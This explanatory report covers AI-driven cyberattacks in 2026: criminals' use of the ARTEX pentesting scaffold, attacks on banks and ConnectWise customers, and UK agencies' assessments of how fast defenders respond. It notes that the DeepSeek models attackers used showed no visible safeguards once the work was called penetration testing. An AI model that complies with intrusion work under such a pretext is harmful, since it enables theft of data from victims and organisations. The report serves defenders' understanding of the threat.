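In July 2026 a programmer released ARTEX, a free scaffold for penetration testing. It has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that criminals and other hostile groups had used it since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The programmer withdrew ARTEX in October and denied any part in the attacks, but other people had already copied it, and one version was on sale.

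iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several attacks. One intruder combined ARTEX with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

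The best-known case shows how easily attempted break-ins can be reported as successful ones. In October attackers compromised ConnectWise, a software company, and used this to target its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. The FBI's statement in *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (News, 2026) mentions only attempts to log in to that many. According to iAfrica, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had compromised. That is about 7% of the attempts, although Huntress may not have found them all.

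The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. These models were cheap, capable enough and showed no visible safeguards when the user called the work penetration testing. None of these attackers needed the model with the highest score on AISI's hardest range. To judge what criminals will do soon, a tester might learn more from the cheapest model that can get into a neglected supplier portal than from the best model available.

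These cases support Lukošiūtė and Swanda's method but make their 2025 rating out of date. ARTEX removed the need to build a scaffold, made attacks cheaper and let small groups attack many victims at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that all three changes would encourage adoption. ARTEX doesn't appear to have created new kinds of attack. CISA says such tools "do not change" attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA had responded to numerous incidents by the end of November, but didn't say how many. Nobody can calculate how much harm the tools have added without knowing that number and how many attacks the same groups would have carried out by hand.

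Some claims of AI involvement rest on much less evidence. On 26 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion attempt and took several services offline. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that payments continued and that the department had found no evidence of stolen personal data. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government had not publicly identified any such tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding.

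### Do defenders still have time?

The ARTEX attacks offer some evidence about defended organisations, which the ranges could not. The FBI says that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate. The outcome then depends on how fast they respond. The water utility that CISA tested took 2 to 20 minutes to isolate each computer, which would be quick enough to interrupt a three-hour intrusion if the alarm came early. The government organisation that CISA tested at the same time would not have stopped even a much slower attacker.

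Even the utility might sometimes be too late. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. Isolation would usually be in time after two minutes but not after twenty. Elastic sells products that speed up the response, so it has an interest in a low figure. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show the attacks in which defenders had an hour.

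AISI says, in a passage Mathur quotes, that an attacker using one of the strongest models still has to get past its safeguards and monitoring, get into the target's network, and then avoid or outpace the people defending it. AISI's Zero Energy range tested none of these obstacles.

### The NCSC's reading

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

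His more worrying judgement, quoted by Help Net Security, is that given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He doesn't say how large a share. The judgement relies as much on the NCSC's knowledge of real networks, which outsiders can't check, as on the range. It is still plausible, because a company like Marlow has an old file-transfer program with a publicly known flaw and a mailbox full of unread alerts, neither of which Zero Energy had.

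Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's reports suggest that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that lag would put a comparable open model in January to March 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the closed models' recent jumps. Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading US models in July. Anyone running a comparable open model would no longer face the first of AISI's obstacles, but would still have to get into the target's systems and avoid its defenders.

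The NCSC's view of attackers' techniques has hardly changed. In May 2025 it forecast that, until 2027, AI would make existing kinds of intrusion more frequent and more damaging rather than create new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. By November 2026 it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It reported that these attacks exploited old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. In its annual report, described in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC says AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It has not reported such an attack so far.

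Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The rest of his advice is familiar, as he admits. He tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, protect administrators' accounts, watch for intruders, keep tested backups and rehearse the response. But he wants them to fix flaws within hours, which is demanding. The federal agency in CISA's exercise took more than two weeks to install an available update.
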